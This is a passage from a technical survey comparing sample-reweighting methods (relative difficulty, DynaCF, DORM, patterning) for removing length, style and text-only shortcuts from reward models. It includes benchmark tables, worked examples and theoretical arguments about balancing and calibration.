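2. computes the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient, SFC = L_t / (L + L_t);
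3. updates the main branch on SFC × L, and the text branch on its own unweighted loss.

The training code stops gradients from passing through the coefficient, which therefore acts as a plain sample weight. Training requires a second model. The developer discards the text branch after training, so the finished reward model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

The coefficient has the same form as relative difficulty in LfF, with the text branch as the shortcut model. Li and colleagues cite RUBi, the earlier method with a question-only branch, but not LfF. The main difference is that LfF needs the GCE loss to bias its shortcut model, whereas the text branch is biased because it receives only text, so it can use the ordinary loss. This restriction also reduces a problem that Sanh and colleagues found, that larger shortcut models learned more of the real task, because a text branch of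 any size cannot learn to check an answer against an image. It can still learn legitimate reasons for preferring an answer, and the coefficient reduces the weight of pairs that those reasons decide.

The next table shows four hypothetical pairs. The update factor is the probability that the main branch assigns to the wrong order, which scales the gradient in ordinary training. The last column is the update factor multiplied by the coefficient.

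| Pair | Text branch's probability for the chosen answer | Main branch's probability | SFC | Ordinary update factor | Weighted update factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text misleads | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Both branches equally sure | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Text is enough | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Text is enough, main branch is wrong | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

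The main branch has equal confidence in its ranking of the first three pairs, so ordinary training would give them equal update factors. With the coefficient, the pair with misleading text has about six times the update factor of the pair that text alone can decide. Ordinary training would give the pair in the last row the largest update factor, because the main branch ranks it wrongly, but the coefficient reduces that factor to almost zero. Training therefore does little to correct the main branch's mistakes on pairs that the text branch ranks correctly. This is useful if the text branch is right because of a shortcut, but harmful if it is right for a good reason.

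Both branches begin with roughly equal losses, so the weights start near 0.5 and spread out as the text branch learns. Training for a single epoch helps keep the weights informative, because the algorithm usually sets a pair's weight before the text branch has trained on that pair. The branch therefore has little chance to memorise the answer, and the method doesn't need early stopping, which JTT does.

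### Gains in accuracy

Reweighting raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD fell in all six combinations. The POVID and RLHF-V test sets have only 400 prompts each, so a single accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. A ten-point gain averaged over six tests is too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs, but the small loss on the training dataset is less certain.

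Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller versions of InternVL2. The average gain on other datasets was 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 6.8 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 10.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models trained in the ordinary way were more accurate overall, but all three sizes transferred poorly from POVID to RLHF-V.

Another version of *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) includes results on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for multimodal reward models that covers hallucination, reasoning and general questions. Li and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark.

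| Training data | Ordinary training (%) | Reweighted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 54.2 | 61.0 |
| POVID | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| RLHF-V | 58.6 | 67.4 |

The gain was smallest for POVID, as expected from the algorithm. The text branch fails on only about one POVID pair in 200, so there are few failures to emphasise, and reweighting cannot add evidence that is missing from the training data.

Training on POVID produced the worst model in the cross-dataset tests but the best one on VL-RewardBench. The ordinary POVID model got 84.6% of the hallucination questions right, compared with 56.9% for the VLFeedback model. Either training on POVID gives a model a real ability to detect hallucinations, or the textual cues in POVID happen to work on VL-RewardBench as well. In both cases, a model's accuracy outside its training data depends heavily on which outside data one tests it on.

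### Choosing among 64 answers

Li and colleagues also tested whether the reward models could pick good answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, a reward model selected one, and GPT-4o scored it. They used three benchmarks: MM-Vet for a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench for helpfulness and reasoning, and MMHal-V for faithfulness to the image. They modified an existing benchmark to make MMHal-V, which gives GPT-4o the image as well as the text.

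| Reward model used for selection | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The reweighted models did better than the ordinary ones in all nine comparisons, but by very different amounts. In three cases, selection with the ordinary model was worse than no selection. The ordinary RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5 points and the LLaVA-Bench score by 0.2, and the ordinary POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7. The reweighted models always beat no selection, although the reweighted POVID model did so by only half a point on LLaVA-Bench.

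They also estimated results for fewer than 64 answers by averaging over all subsets of a given size. As the number of answers grew, the ordinary VLFeedback model showed signs of overoptimisation, in which a higher reward no longer means a better answer, while the reweighted model was less affected.

The benefit was smaller when the reward model was used to train a policy. The other version of the paper reports results after one pass of reinforcement learning over 80,000 VLFeedback samples. With the ordinary reward model, the policy scored 43.5 on MM-Vet, 76.3 on LLaVA-Bench and 3.46 on MMHal-V. With the reweighted one, it scored 44.1, 77.8 and 3.58. All three differences favor the reweighted model, but without repeated runs, differences this small are weak evidence on their own.

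### Missing comparisons

Li and colleagues compared their algorithm only with ordinary training. On VL-RewardBench they also listed scores for outside models such as GPT-4o and IXC-2.5-Reward, but those models differ from theirs in much more than the weighting of pairs. They did not test LfF, JTT, a product of experts or any other debiasing method, although a product of experts would have been easy to include because it needs the same two branches. They also did not try fixed weights from a text-only model trained beforehand. The results show that a text-only model's failures are useful for weighting, but not that this coefficient is the best way to use them or that the weights need to adapt during training. An appendix gives a theoretical argument for the coefficient, but that argument does not replace the missing comparisons.

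The selection and reinforcement learning results also depend on a single judge, GPT-4o, which may have text biases of its own. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites evidence that multimodal judges favour the more informative of two answers even when it contradicts the image, and that giving judges the image raised their accuracy on VL-RewardBench by less than 5%. The cross-dataset results are more convincing because they do not depend on GPT-4o's scores.

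Li and colleagues propose adapting the method to other biases by replacing the text branch, for example with one that receives only the image or only its background. They report no experiments with these variants. Reward models that judge only text have no image to withhold. A developer could withhold the prompt instead, but a model can often judge an answer's clarity or safety without seeing the prompt, so this branch would learn many legitimate preferences as well as biases.

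### Related work in 2026

No independent replication appears to exist yet. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, cite Li and colleagues' finding about inserted errors, but they change the data instead of the weights. For most prompts, they have one model write all the candidate answers, so that chosen and rejected answers share a similar style. When all the candidates are too good, they add noise to the image and have the same model answer again, so the worse answers come from poorer visual information and not from edits to the text. GPT-5.2 scores the candidates with access to a reference answer.

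Zhang and colleagues also cleaned five existing datasets, including VLFeedback and POVID. Their own data gave an overall accuracy of 79.4% across three benchmarks. Adding the five datasets without cleaning lowered this to 75.5%, while adding them after cleaning raised it to 80.5%. When a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the cleaning method treats this as a possible labelling error, and other models vote on the label and may reverse it. Li and colleagues' method instead assumes the label is right and gives the pair more weight when the text branch fails on it. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two approaches. Their final model scored 83.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with Li and colleagues' best score of 75.2%, but it used a newer base model and 929,000 pairs, so the difference is weak evidence about reweighting.

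Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, address a closely related problem they call visual grounding failure, in which a judge's accuracy is above chance even though its scores hardly depend on the image. They trained a judge to describe the images, list the claims in each answer, check those claims against its descriptions, and then give scores. They used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for correct verdicts and for reversing its preference when the two answers swapped places.

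Before this training, Kumar and colleagues tested the base model with the correct images, images from other examples, and a blank grey square. Accuracy approached chance with either of the last two, whereas Li and colleagues measured a drop of only 2.8 points when they removed images. Kumar and colleagues' base model had not trained on a preference dataset with textual cues, and their benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, includes tasks such as image editing, where the text alone gives little information. The same test can therefore suggest heavy or slight reliance on images, depending on the model and the data.

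*A Low Grounding Score* warns that an auditor may make the opposite mistake, seeing that changing the image has little effect on a judge's verdicts and wrongly concluding that the judge ignores images. Li and colleagues' tests without images carry a similar risk. When the text is enough to identify the chosen answer, removing the image lowers accuracy only slightly, even for a model that would use the image on a harder pair. The below-chance transfer from POVID to RLHF-V is therefore better evidence of a harmful shortcut than the small drop in accuracy on POVID.

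## Weights based on rewrites, uncertainty and influence

Three methods set sample weights without a shortcut model. DynaCF rewrites the chosen answer in a plainer style and measures how much the margin changes. DORM combines the model's uncertainty with its disagreement with the label, then adjusts the weights using a validation set. Patterning estimates how each training pair affects the loss on a benchmark and solves for the weights that should move that loss in a chosen direction.

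### DynaCF: sensitivity to a change of style

A longer or better formatted answer may deserve the higher score. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the chosen answer's style, keeps its content the same, and tests whether the model still scores it above the rejected answer.

Before training, fixed rules produce several rewrites of each chosen answer. They strip out Markdown, cut repetition and closing summaries, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. They also shorten the answer, but only if it is much longer than the rejected one. A valid rewrite must have at least 55% token overlap with the original, or 75% for code and 85% for maths. Rewrites of maths and code must also keep every number. The prompt and the rejected answer never change.

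During training, the current reward model scores the rewrites. If m is the original margin and m_k is the margin with the k-th rewrite in place of the chosen answer, the sensitivity s and the sample weight w are

s = average of |m − m_k| + μ × (share of rewrites with m_k < 0)

w = max(0.1, 1 − γs)

The constant μ sets an extra penalty for preference flips, where the rejected answer scores higher than the rewrite. With γ = 1, as in the main experiments, a pair whose only rewrite lowers the margin from 2.0 to 1.7 gets a weight of 0.7. Weights never fall below 0.1, so every pair stays in training. Pairs without a valid rewrite keep a weight of 1, as do all pairs during the first 5% of training.

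LfF gives more weight to pairs where the shortcut fails, whereas DynaCF gives less weight to pairs where the model seems to rely on it. The two methods can have the same effect on the balance between the groups.

The formula uses raw score differences, so doubling all of a model's scores would double the first term of s without changing any ranking. Weights will therefore tend to fall as margins grow during training. The flip penalty also applies to pairs that the model already ranked wrongly before the rewrite, so some bias-conflicting pairs will lose weight even though the rewrite didn't change their ranking.

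Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 language model as reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 67.9 |
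| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 68.0 |

Accuracy on Hard, where the wrong answer has the richer style, rose by 8.7 and 4.6 points, while accuracy on Easy barely fell. Accuracy also rose on Normal, where the two answers match in style, which suggests that the models became better at judging content too. Much of the bias remains, though: the smaller model still scores 41 points lower on Hard than on Easy. The gain on RewardBench 2 is close to zero for the larger model.

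Scoring the rewrites increased the computing resources needed for training by 12–13%. Liu, Miao and colleagues also tried using the rewrites as extra training pairs, with a second loss that rewarded the model for ranking each rewrite above the rejected answer. This lowered the overall RM-Bench score from 73.1% to between 71.8% and 72.6%, depending on the weight of the second loss.

DynaCF depends on its rewriting rules. If a rule removes something useful, the margin should change, and DynaCF will wrongly treat the change as a sign of a shortcut. The rules also cover only the biases their designers thought of, and never alter the rejected answer.

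### DORM: uncertainty and disagreement

*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses noisy labels and uneven data quality. Its reward model predicts ratings on 12 attributes, such as helpfulness, and training minimises a weighted squared error instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. The weighting has two stages.

The first stage runs the model several times on each example with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. If r is the label and r̄ is the average prediction, the initial weight is

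w⁰ = exp(u − γq), with q = |r − r̄| / (highest prediction − lowest prediction)

where u is the variance of the predictions. Uncertainty raises the weight, because the model may have something to learn from the example. Disagreement with the label lowers it, because the label may be wrong. The two quantities are not independent. The spread of the predictions is the denominator of q, so the same error counts as a larger disagreement when the model is more certain.

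Zhang and colleagues tested whether this separates hard examples from noisy ones by comparing 1,000 examples whose two answers had close human scores with 1,000 whose scores they had altered at random. The hard examples had an average u of 0.23 and an average q of 0.34, while the noisy ones had an average u of 0.14 and an average q of 0.62. With γ = 1, an example with the hard group's averages would get a weight of 0.90, and one with the noisy group's averages would get 0.62. The noise was artificial and may not resemble real annotators' mistakes.

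The second stage adjusts the weights by two-level (bilevel) optimisation:

choose w to minimise L_val(θ*(w)) + β Σ (w_i − w_i⁰)²

where θ*(w) is the model that results from training with weights w, and L_val is its loss on a validation set. The second term keeps the weights near their initial values. Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every candidate set of weights. DORM instead trains two copies of the model side by side. The main copy learns from the weighted training data and the validation data, and the auxiliary copy learns only from the weighted training data. At each step, the weights change by

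change in w_i ∝ α × (auxiliary copy's loss on i − main copy's loss on i) − 2β(w_i − w_i⁰)

An example therefore gains weight if learning from the validation set makes it easier to predict.

A 12-billion-parameter model trained with DORM on 50,000 examples, with another 5,000 for validation, scored 90.5% on the original RewardBench. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, scored 90.4% after training on about 585,000 examples. DORM used far less data than ArmoRM, but URM-Llama3-8B, listed in the same table, scored 89.9% with only 20,000 examples.

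The comparison with ordinary training is more informative.

| Training method | RewardBench, 3,500 validation examples (%) | RewardBench, 10,000 validation examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Initial weights only | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| Two-level optimisation only | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| Both stages | 90.2 | 91.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the second stage. The first two methods also received the validation examples as training data, so DORM did not have more data. But its main copy trains on validation examples at every step and may use them more often than ordinary training does. Using those examples equally often in ordinary training would have tested how much of the gain comes from the learned weights.

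Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on preferences labelled by the different reward models. The policy trained on DORM's labels beat the one trained on an ordinary reward model's labels 61.2% of the time. The judge was another reward model, which may have its own style biases.

### What a validation set can correct

To save computation, Zhang and colleagues set one weight for each of their five datasets instead of one for each example, so their experiments do not test whether the second stage can find individual bias-conflicting pairs. The experiments also lack a benchmark that separates style from content, such as RM-Bench, so they give little direct evidence about shortcuts.

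One of the five datasets, OffsetBias, was designed to counter common biases in judge models. During training its weight fell from 0.16 to 0.06, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign of noisy or less reliable data. But the validation examples came from the same five datasets in equal numbers. If most of those datasets share a shortcut, using it lowers the validation loss, so a dataset that counteracts it can get a low weight even if its data is reliable.

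A theoretical result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, depends on the same point. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that, under ideal conditions, two-level reweighting can recover the solution that clean labels would give. One condition is that the validation set has the clean preference probabilities. If those probabilities contain a length bias, the same argument leads to a length-biased solution.

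Two-level methods can also put nearly all the weight on a few examples. In *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, Ivanova and Ablin (2023) trained a digit classifier on 8,000 images, 90% of which had wrong labels. When they updated the weights at a moderate speed relative to the model, the method identified the correctly labelled images. When they updated them much faster, almost all the weights fell to zero, and in the worst case a single image kept all the weight.

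In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, Du, Li and Yang (2026) found a similar problem in ScaleBiO, which also compares a main and an auxiliary model. They proved that if both models stay fixed, the example with the largest loss difference eventually gets all the weight. They also found that a network trained with this objective to predict the weights tends to rely on easy-to-learn features, so it can learn a shortcut itself.

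DORM is partly protected because it keeps the weights close to their initial values and learns only five of them. In the run that Zhang and colleagues tracked, no dataset's average weight fell to zero. Learning a separate weight for each of 50,000 pairs would be riskier.

### Patterning: the effect of each pair on a benchmark

Patterning starts from a trained, biased reward model and estimates how changing each pair's weight would affect the model. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) introduced the technique on small models, including a language model with 3 million parameters, in which it could speed up or delay the formation of a particular circuit. Wang and colleagues then applied it to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs.

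Influence functions estimate how a single training example affects a model's predictions. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used them to detect annotators' biases in preference data. Patterning uses a closely related quantity, called a susceptibility, but averages over many models close to the trained one.

To get these models, Wang and colleagues continued training from the finished reward model while adding random noise to its parameters and pulling them back towards their starting values. They sampled 400 versions of the model along the way. For each version, they recorded the loss on every training pair and the average loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits. The susceptibility of a split to pair j is

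χ_j = −Cov(φ, ℓ_j − L)

where φ is the loss on the split, ℓ_j is the loss on the pair, and L is the average training loss. If the versions that do unusually well on pair j also tend to do well on Hard, χ_j is negative for Hard, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

The user then chooses a target dμ, the desired change in each split's loss. The weights are

ρ_j = 1 + α (χ⁺ dμ)_j

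Here χ is the table of all susceptibilities, χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, and α sets the strength. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest change in weights, measured by the sum of squares, that would produce the target if the losses responded linearly. The main target was (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, or a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on the other two. The changes were too large for the linear approximation to be reliable, so Wang and colleagues took the direction from the theory and tuned α by experiment.

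Wang and colleagues computed the weights once and then trained a new reward model from scratch. For 5.3% of pairs, the formula gave a negative weight. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in these pairs and used the weight's absolute value, so the new model learned to prefer answers that the original labels had rejected. Swapping multiplies the gradient that a negative weight would give by e^m, where m is the margin in the original order. At a margin of 3, this factor is about 20.

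### What patterning changed

The table shows changes in accuracy from ordinary training, in percentage points. All rows except the last are averages over five runs.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target with 3 losses | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Same, with short-refusal pairs reset to 1 | −10.9 | +0.1 | +14.6 | −1.4 |
| Target with 15 losses | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
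| Length only (one run) | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |

With the main target, the gain on Hard almost equals the loss on Easy. Any successful correction should cause some loss on Easy, because a biased model gets some of those comparisons right only by favouring the style. Patterning greatly reduced the model's preference for rich style, but the small fall on Normal suggests that it did not improve the model's judgement of content.

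The effect also varied by domain. In chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, so the bias almost disappeared. In code, the bias barely changed, with Easy accuracy still at 73% and Hard at 29%.

The worst side effect was in the safety-response domain, where accuracy on Easy fell by 44.1 points. This domain contains harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response is a helpful answer, and the wrong one is a refusal. On Easy, the helpful answer has the richer style.

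Wang and colleagues found 2,112 similar pairs in the training data, in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27.3% of them had their labels swapped. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no rejected refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length explains only about 60% of the reduction.

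When they reset the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained, the 44.1-point loss shrank to 13.3 points, and the improvement on Hard remained. This is good evidence for the explanation because it comes from changing the suspected cause. It also shows that using sample weights lets a developer trace a failure to particular pairs and correct them.

Using a more detailed target that had a separate loss for each difficulty level in each of five domains avoided most of the damage. Easy accuracy in the safety-response domain fell by only 1.7 points. Overall RM-Bench accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points, and the share of swapped labels rose to 18.1%.

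The patterning weights have a correlation of only −0.23 with the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues also tested weights of a similar overall size based on length alone. These overcorrected badly, giving 72.0% on Hard and 46.3% on Easy. However, the researchers did not tune the strength of the length-only weights, so a gentler version might still match the patterning result.

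They also reused the weights from the 9-billion-parameter model to train other models. On Hard, accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6. The weights seem to transfer well within a model family but poorly outside it. Reusing them saves a lot of computation, because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end B200 AI chips.

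Wang and colleagues derived the targets for all the RM-Bench results from RM-Bench itself, which weakens those results. With the main target, each weight depends on only three average losses, which limits how closely the weights can fit individual test questions, but the averages still come from those questions. The transfer experiments have the same problem because they use the same weights and benchmark. RewardBench 2 is not a fully independent check either, since Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the targets. Computing the weights from half of RM-Bench's prompts and testing on the other half would have been fairer. With the 15-loss target, the gain on RM-Bench and the drop on RewardBench 2 are what one would expect if the weights had partly fitted RM-Bench.

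### Fixed and continually updated weights

Patterning's weights stay fixed during retraining, while DynaCF updates its weights throughout. Liu, Miao and colleagues compared update schedules for DynaCF, using Qwen3-4B and RM-Bench.

| When the model's sensitivity is measured | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Once, before training | 88.7 | 72.1 | 38.5 |
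| Once, after the first 5% of training | 90.0 | 73.2 | 40.2 |
| After every 20% of training | 90.6 | 75.2 | 44.1 |
| After every 10% | 90.8 | 76.1 | 46.3 |
| After every 5% | 91.0 | 77.2 | 48.4 |
| Throughout training | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |

Scores fixed before training did worse than no reweighting. Liu, Miao and colleagues explain that the model has not yet formed the preferences that make it rely on a shortcut, so its early sensitivity identifies the wrong pairs. Single measurements need some caution because, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, Hard accuracy under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. The 1.1-point deficit in the third row could therefore be chance. The steady improvement with more frequent updates is more convincing.

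This does not show that fixed weights are bad in general. Patterning and JTT both compute fixed weights from a model that has already trained on the data. Liu, Miao and colleagues measured theirs before training or very near its start, and did not try fixed scores from a finished model.

Fixed weights keep correcting for a shortcut even after the new model has stopped using it, so they can overcorrect. DynaCF's weights should return towards 1 as the model becomes less sensitive to style. This makes overcorrection less likely, but it also weakens the correction before the bias is gone, which may be one reason DynaCF left a larger gap between Easy and Hard than patterning did.

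When weights are learned from validation loss, updating them frequently can be harmful. Das, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, studied how to weight whole groups of training data and gave an example with one parameter, θ. One group has the loss θ²/2, the other has (θ − 1)²/2, and the validation loss is the same as the first. All the weight should therefore go to the first group, which pulls θ to 0. But if θ starts at a large negative value, both groups pull it in the right direction, and the second pulls slightly harder. A method that looks only one step ahead therefore shifts weight to the second group until the first has none, while a method that looks further ahead avoids this problem.

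Das and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed total number of training steps, the best interval between weight updates grows with that total. Their proof assumes strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, unlike the losses of large neural networks. The result is more relevant to DORM, which updates its weights at every step, than to DynaCF, which only measures the current model's sensitivity and so does not have to predict how a weight will affect later training.

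### The same two pairs under each method

Suppose a reward model is biased towards long answers, and two pairs are both labelled correctly. In pair A, which is bias-aligned, the chosen answer is longer, and the model ranks the pair correctly with a margin of 2. In pair B, which is bias-conflicting, the chosen answer is shorter, and the model ranks the pair wrongly with a margin of −1.

The table shows the sample weights under these assumptions:

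- For relative difficulty, the shortcut model uses only length and trains with GCE. As in the earlier 80/20 example, it gives the longer answer a probability of 0.99.
- For DynaCF, shortening the chosen answer in pair A lowers the margin to 1.2. Pair B has no valid rewrite in one case. In the other, removing its formatting lowers the margin to −1.1, and the flip penalty μ is 0.5.
- For DORM, only the first stage applies, with a separate weight for each pair and γ = 1. The model is equally certain about both pairs (u = 0.1), but disagrees more with the label on pair B (q = 1.0) than on pair A (q = 0.2).
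- For patterning, the weights lie one standard deviation below and above the average in Wang and colleagues' main experiment.

| Method | Weight of A (aligned) | Weight of B (conflicting) | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative difficulty | 0.07 | 0.78 | 10.6 |
| DynaCF, no valid rewrite for B | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| DynaCF, formatting rewrite for B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| DORM, first stage | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
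| Patterning | 0.40 | 1.53 | 3.8 |

Pair B is the difficult one for the reward model, but the methods give it more weight for different reasons. Relative difficulty raises B's weight because the length-only model fails badly on it. DynaCF gives B more relative weight mainly by lowering A's weight, though the flip penalty partly cancels this advantage. Patterning gives B more weight because training on it should improve performance on Hard, whatever the model's current loss on the pair.

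By contrast, DORM's first stage treats a confident disagreement with the label as a likely labelling error, so it gives less weight to the pair that could correct the bias. Its second stage could reverse this if it used pair-level weights and a validation set in which long and short answers were preferred equally often. It would be unlikely to do so if the validation set had the same length bias as the training data.

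If pair B were mislabelled, DORM's low weight would be the right choice, and the other methods would be giving extra weight to a wrong label.

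## Theoretical arguments for reweighting and their premises

Relative difficulty began as a practical rule, and *Learning from Failure* offers no proof that the resulting weights remove a bias.

A balancing argument proves that a weight other than relative difficulty makes the label independent of the shortcut. An appendix to *The Devil Is in the Details* gives two arguments about relative difficulty itself, but they prove much less. One treats the weight as a measure of the information in the image, and the other links it to distributionally robust optimisation.

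### Balancing the label and the shortcut

Suppose that the two answers in each pair appear in random order. Let y be the label, which says whether people chose the first answer or the second. Let z be the shortcut, such as the difference in length, and let x be the full pair. The training distribution is then

p(x, y, z) = p(z) p(y | z) p(x | y, z)

The bias lies in p(y | z), which describes how well the shortcut predicts the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, cancelled this factor by giving each example the weight

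w = p(y) / p(y | z)

The weighted distribution is

w p(x, y, z) = p(z) p(y) p(x | y, z)

In this distribution the label and the shortcut are independent. The last factor is unchanged, so pairs with a given label and length difference are distributed as before. Because the order of the answers is random, each label has probability ½, so the weight is proportional to 1/p(label | shortcut).

In the earlier 80/20 example, each aligned pair gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each conflicting pair gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each group then has a total weight of 50. If length predicts the label better when the length difference is large, the formula balances the groups separately at each size of difference. Singhal and colleagues sought the same balance by discarding pairs, whereas weighting keeps them all.

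Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, worked out what the best possible model learns from data weighted in this way. Its probability for each label is proportional to p(y | x)/p(y | z). For a preference pair, this means that its margin is

m* = M − s

where M is the margin of the best model trained without weights, and s is the margin that the shortcut alone would justify. If all the evidence gives the longer answer a probability of 0.9 and length alone gives it 0.8, then m* = 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, a probability of 0.69.

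The product of experts has the same optimum, so in theory it differs from balancing only in how training gets there. Clark and colleagues justified it by noting that one usually can't build an input that lacks the bias but keeps everything else. Subtracting the shortcut's contribution gives the prediction one would make from such an input, provided that the independence assumption described earlier holds. (Whether independence between label and shortcut also makes the model's score insensitive to the shortcut is a separate question.)

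### Relative difficulty as a milder weight

The balancing weight has no upper limit, while relative difficulty always lies between 0 and 1. The table compares the two for different strengths of the length shortcut. It assumes that the shortcut model's probabilities match the true frequencies and that the main model has the same loss on every pair. The effective number of pairs is (Σw)²/Σw², a standard estimate of how many equally weighted pairs would be as informative. The last two columns show the percentage of total weight that relative difficulty gives to the conflicting pairs. Balancing always gives them 50%.

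| Pairs won by the longer answer (%) | Balancing weight, aligned | Balancing weight, conflicting | Effective pairs per 100 after balancing | Relative difficulty, main model's loss 0.69 (%) | Relative difficulty, main model's loss 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 96 | 47 | 42 |
| 80 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 64 | 42 | 25 |
| 95 | 0.53 | 10 | 19 | 38 | 13 |
| 99 | 0.51 | 50 | 4 | 38 | 10 |

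At the start of training, before the main model has learned anything, relative difficulty gives the conflicting pairs close to 40% of the weight even if they make up only 1% of the data. This roughly approximates balancing, so the argument gives relative difficulty some support at that stage. The approximation gets worse as the main model improves, most of all when the shortcut is strong.

Tempering is another way to soften the weights. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses

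w = 1 / (confidence^λ + ε)

and rescales the weights to average 1. Despite its name, this method weights examples and doesn't combine two models' predictions. The constant ε limits the largest weight, and a λ below 1 brings the weights closer together. With λ = 0.5 and a negligible ε, the conflicting pairs in the 80/20 example would get 33% of the total weight.

In that calculation, "confidence" is the probability of the correct label. If it is instead the probability the shortcut model gives to its predicted label, the length-only model has a confidence of 0.8 on all 100 pairs, so the weights are all equal. The weights can balance the data only if they depend on the correct label.

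### A shortcut model that learns real quality

The balancing argument assumes that everything the shortcut model learns is bias. Suppose one answer contradicts itself, so a text-only model gives the other a probability of 0.95. If the image adds no information, the probability given the full evidence is also 0.95, so m* = 0. Exact balancing with this shortcut model would train the main model to be indifferent between the two answers.

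Puli and colleagues, whose task was detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, avoided this problem by training the shortcut model on only the outer border of each image. The border can reveal which hospital took the X-ray, but it doesn't show the lungs. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one hospital dataset and 90% of the healthy images from another, and the test data reversed this pattern. Accuracy on the test data was 37% with ordinary training and 61% with their method. The method also penalises a representation for depending on the border, so the improvement may not be due to the weights alone.

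A text-only branch for multimodal reward models has no such protection, because the text contains both shortcuts and good reasons. The mildness of relative difficulty is an advantage here. It reduces the weight of pairs that can be decided from the text, but does not fully balance them, which may help explain why Li and colleagues' accuracy on their training datasets fell by only 1.2 points.

Length poses the same problem on a smaller scale. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) measured how much various features help a small language model, T5, predict preferences. On SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes, the full text provided 0.117 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit for a choice between two answers. Length alone provided 0.066 bits on SHP and 0.037 bits on a set of crowdworkers' judgements of helpfulness.

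Balancing SHP by length would remove a cue that carries over half as much information as the full text. Some of that may be bias, but longer comments may also be more useful. The measurements can't separate the two, because they record only how well length predicts the votes. Even so, the full text provided another 0.069 bits beyond length, so a balanced model would still have something to learn. (These estimates come from separately trained models and need not add up exactly.)

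### Calibration

The balancing weight divides by a probability, so the shortcut model must be well calibrated. Among pairs to which it assigns a probability of 0.8, it should be right about 80% of the time. If, in the example above, it assigns the longer answer a probability of 0.95 when the correct probability based on length alone is 0.8, the main model's optimal margin falls from 0.81 to 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75, and the main model scores the shorter answer higher.

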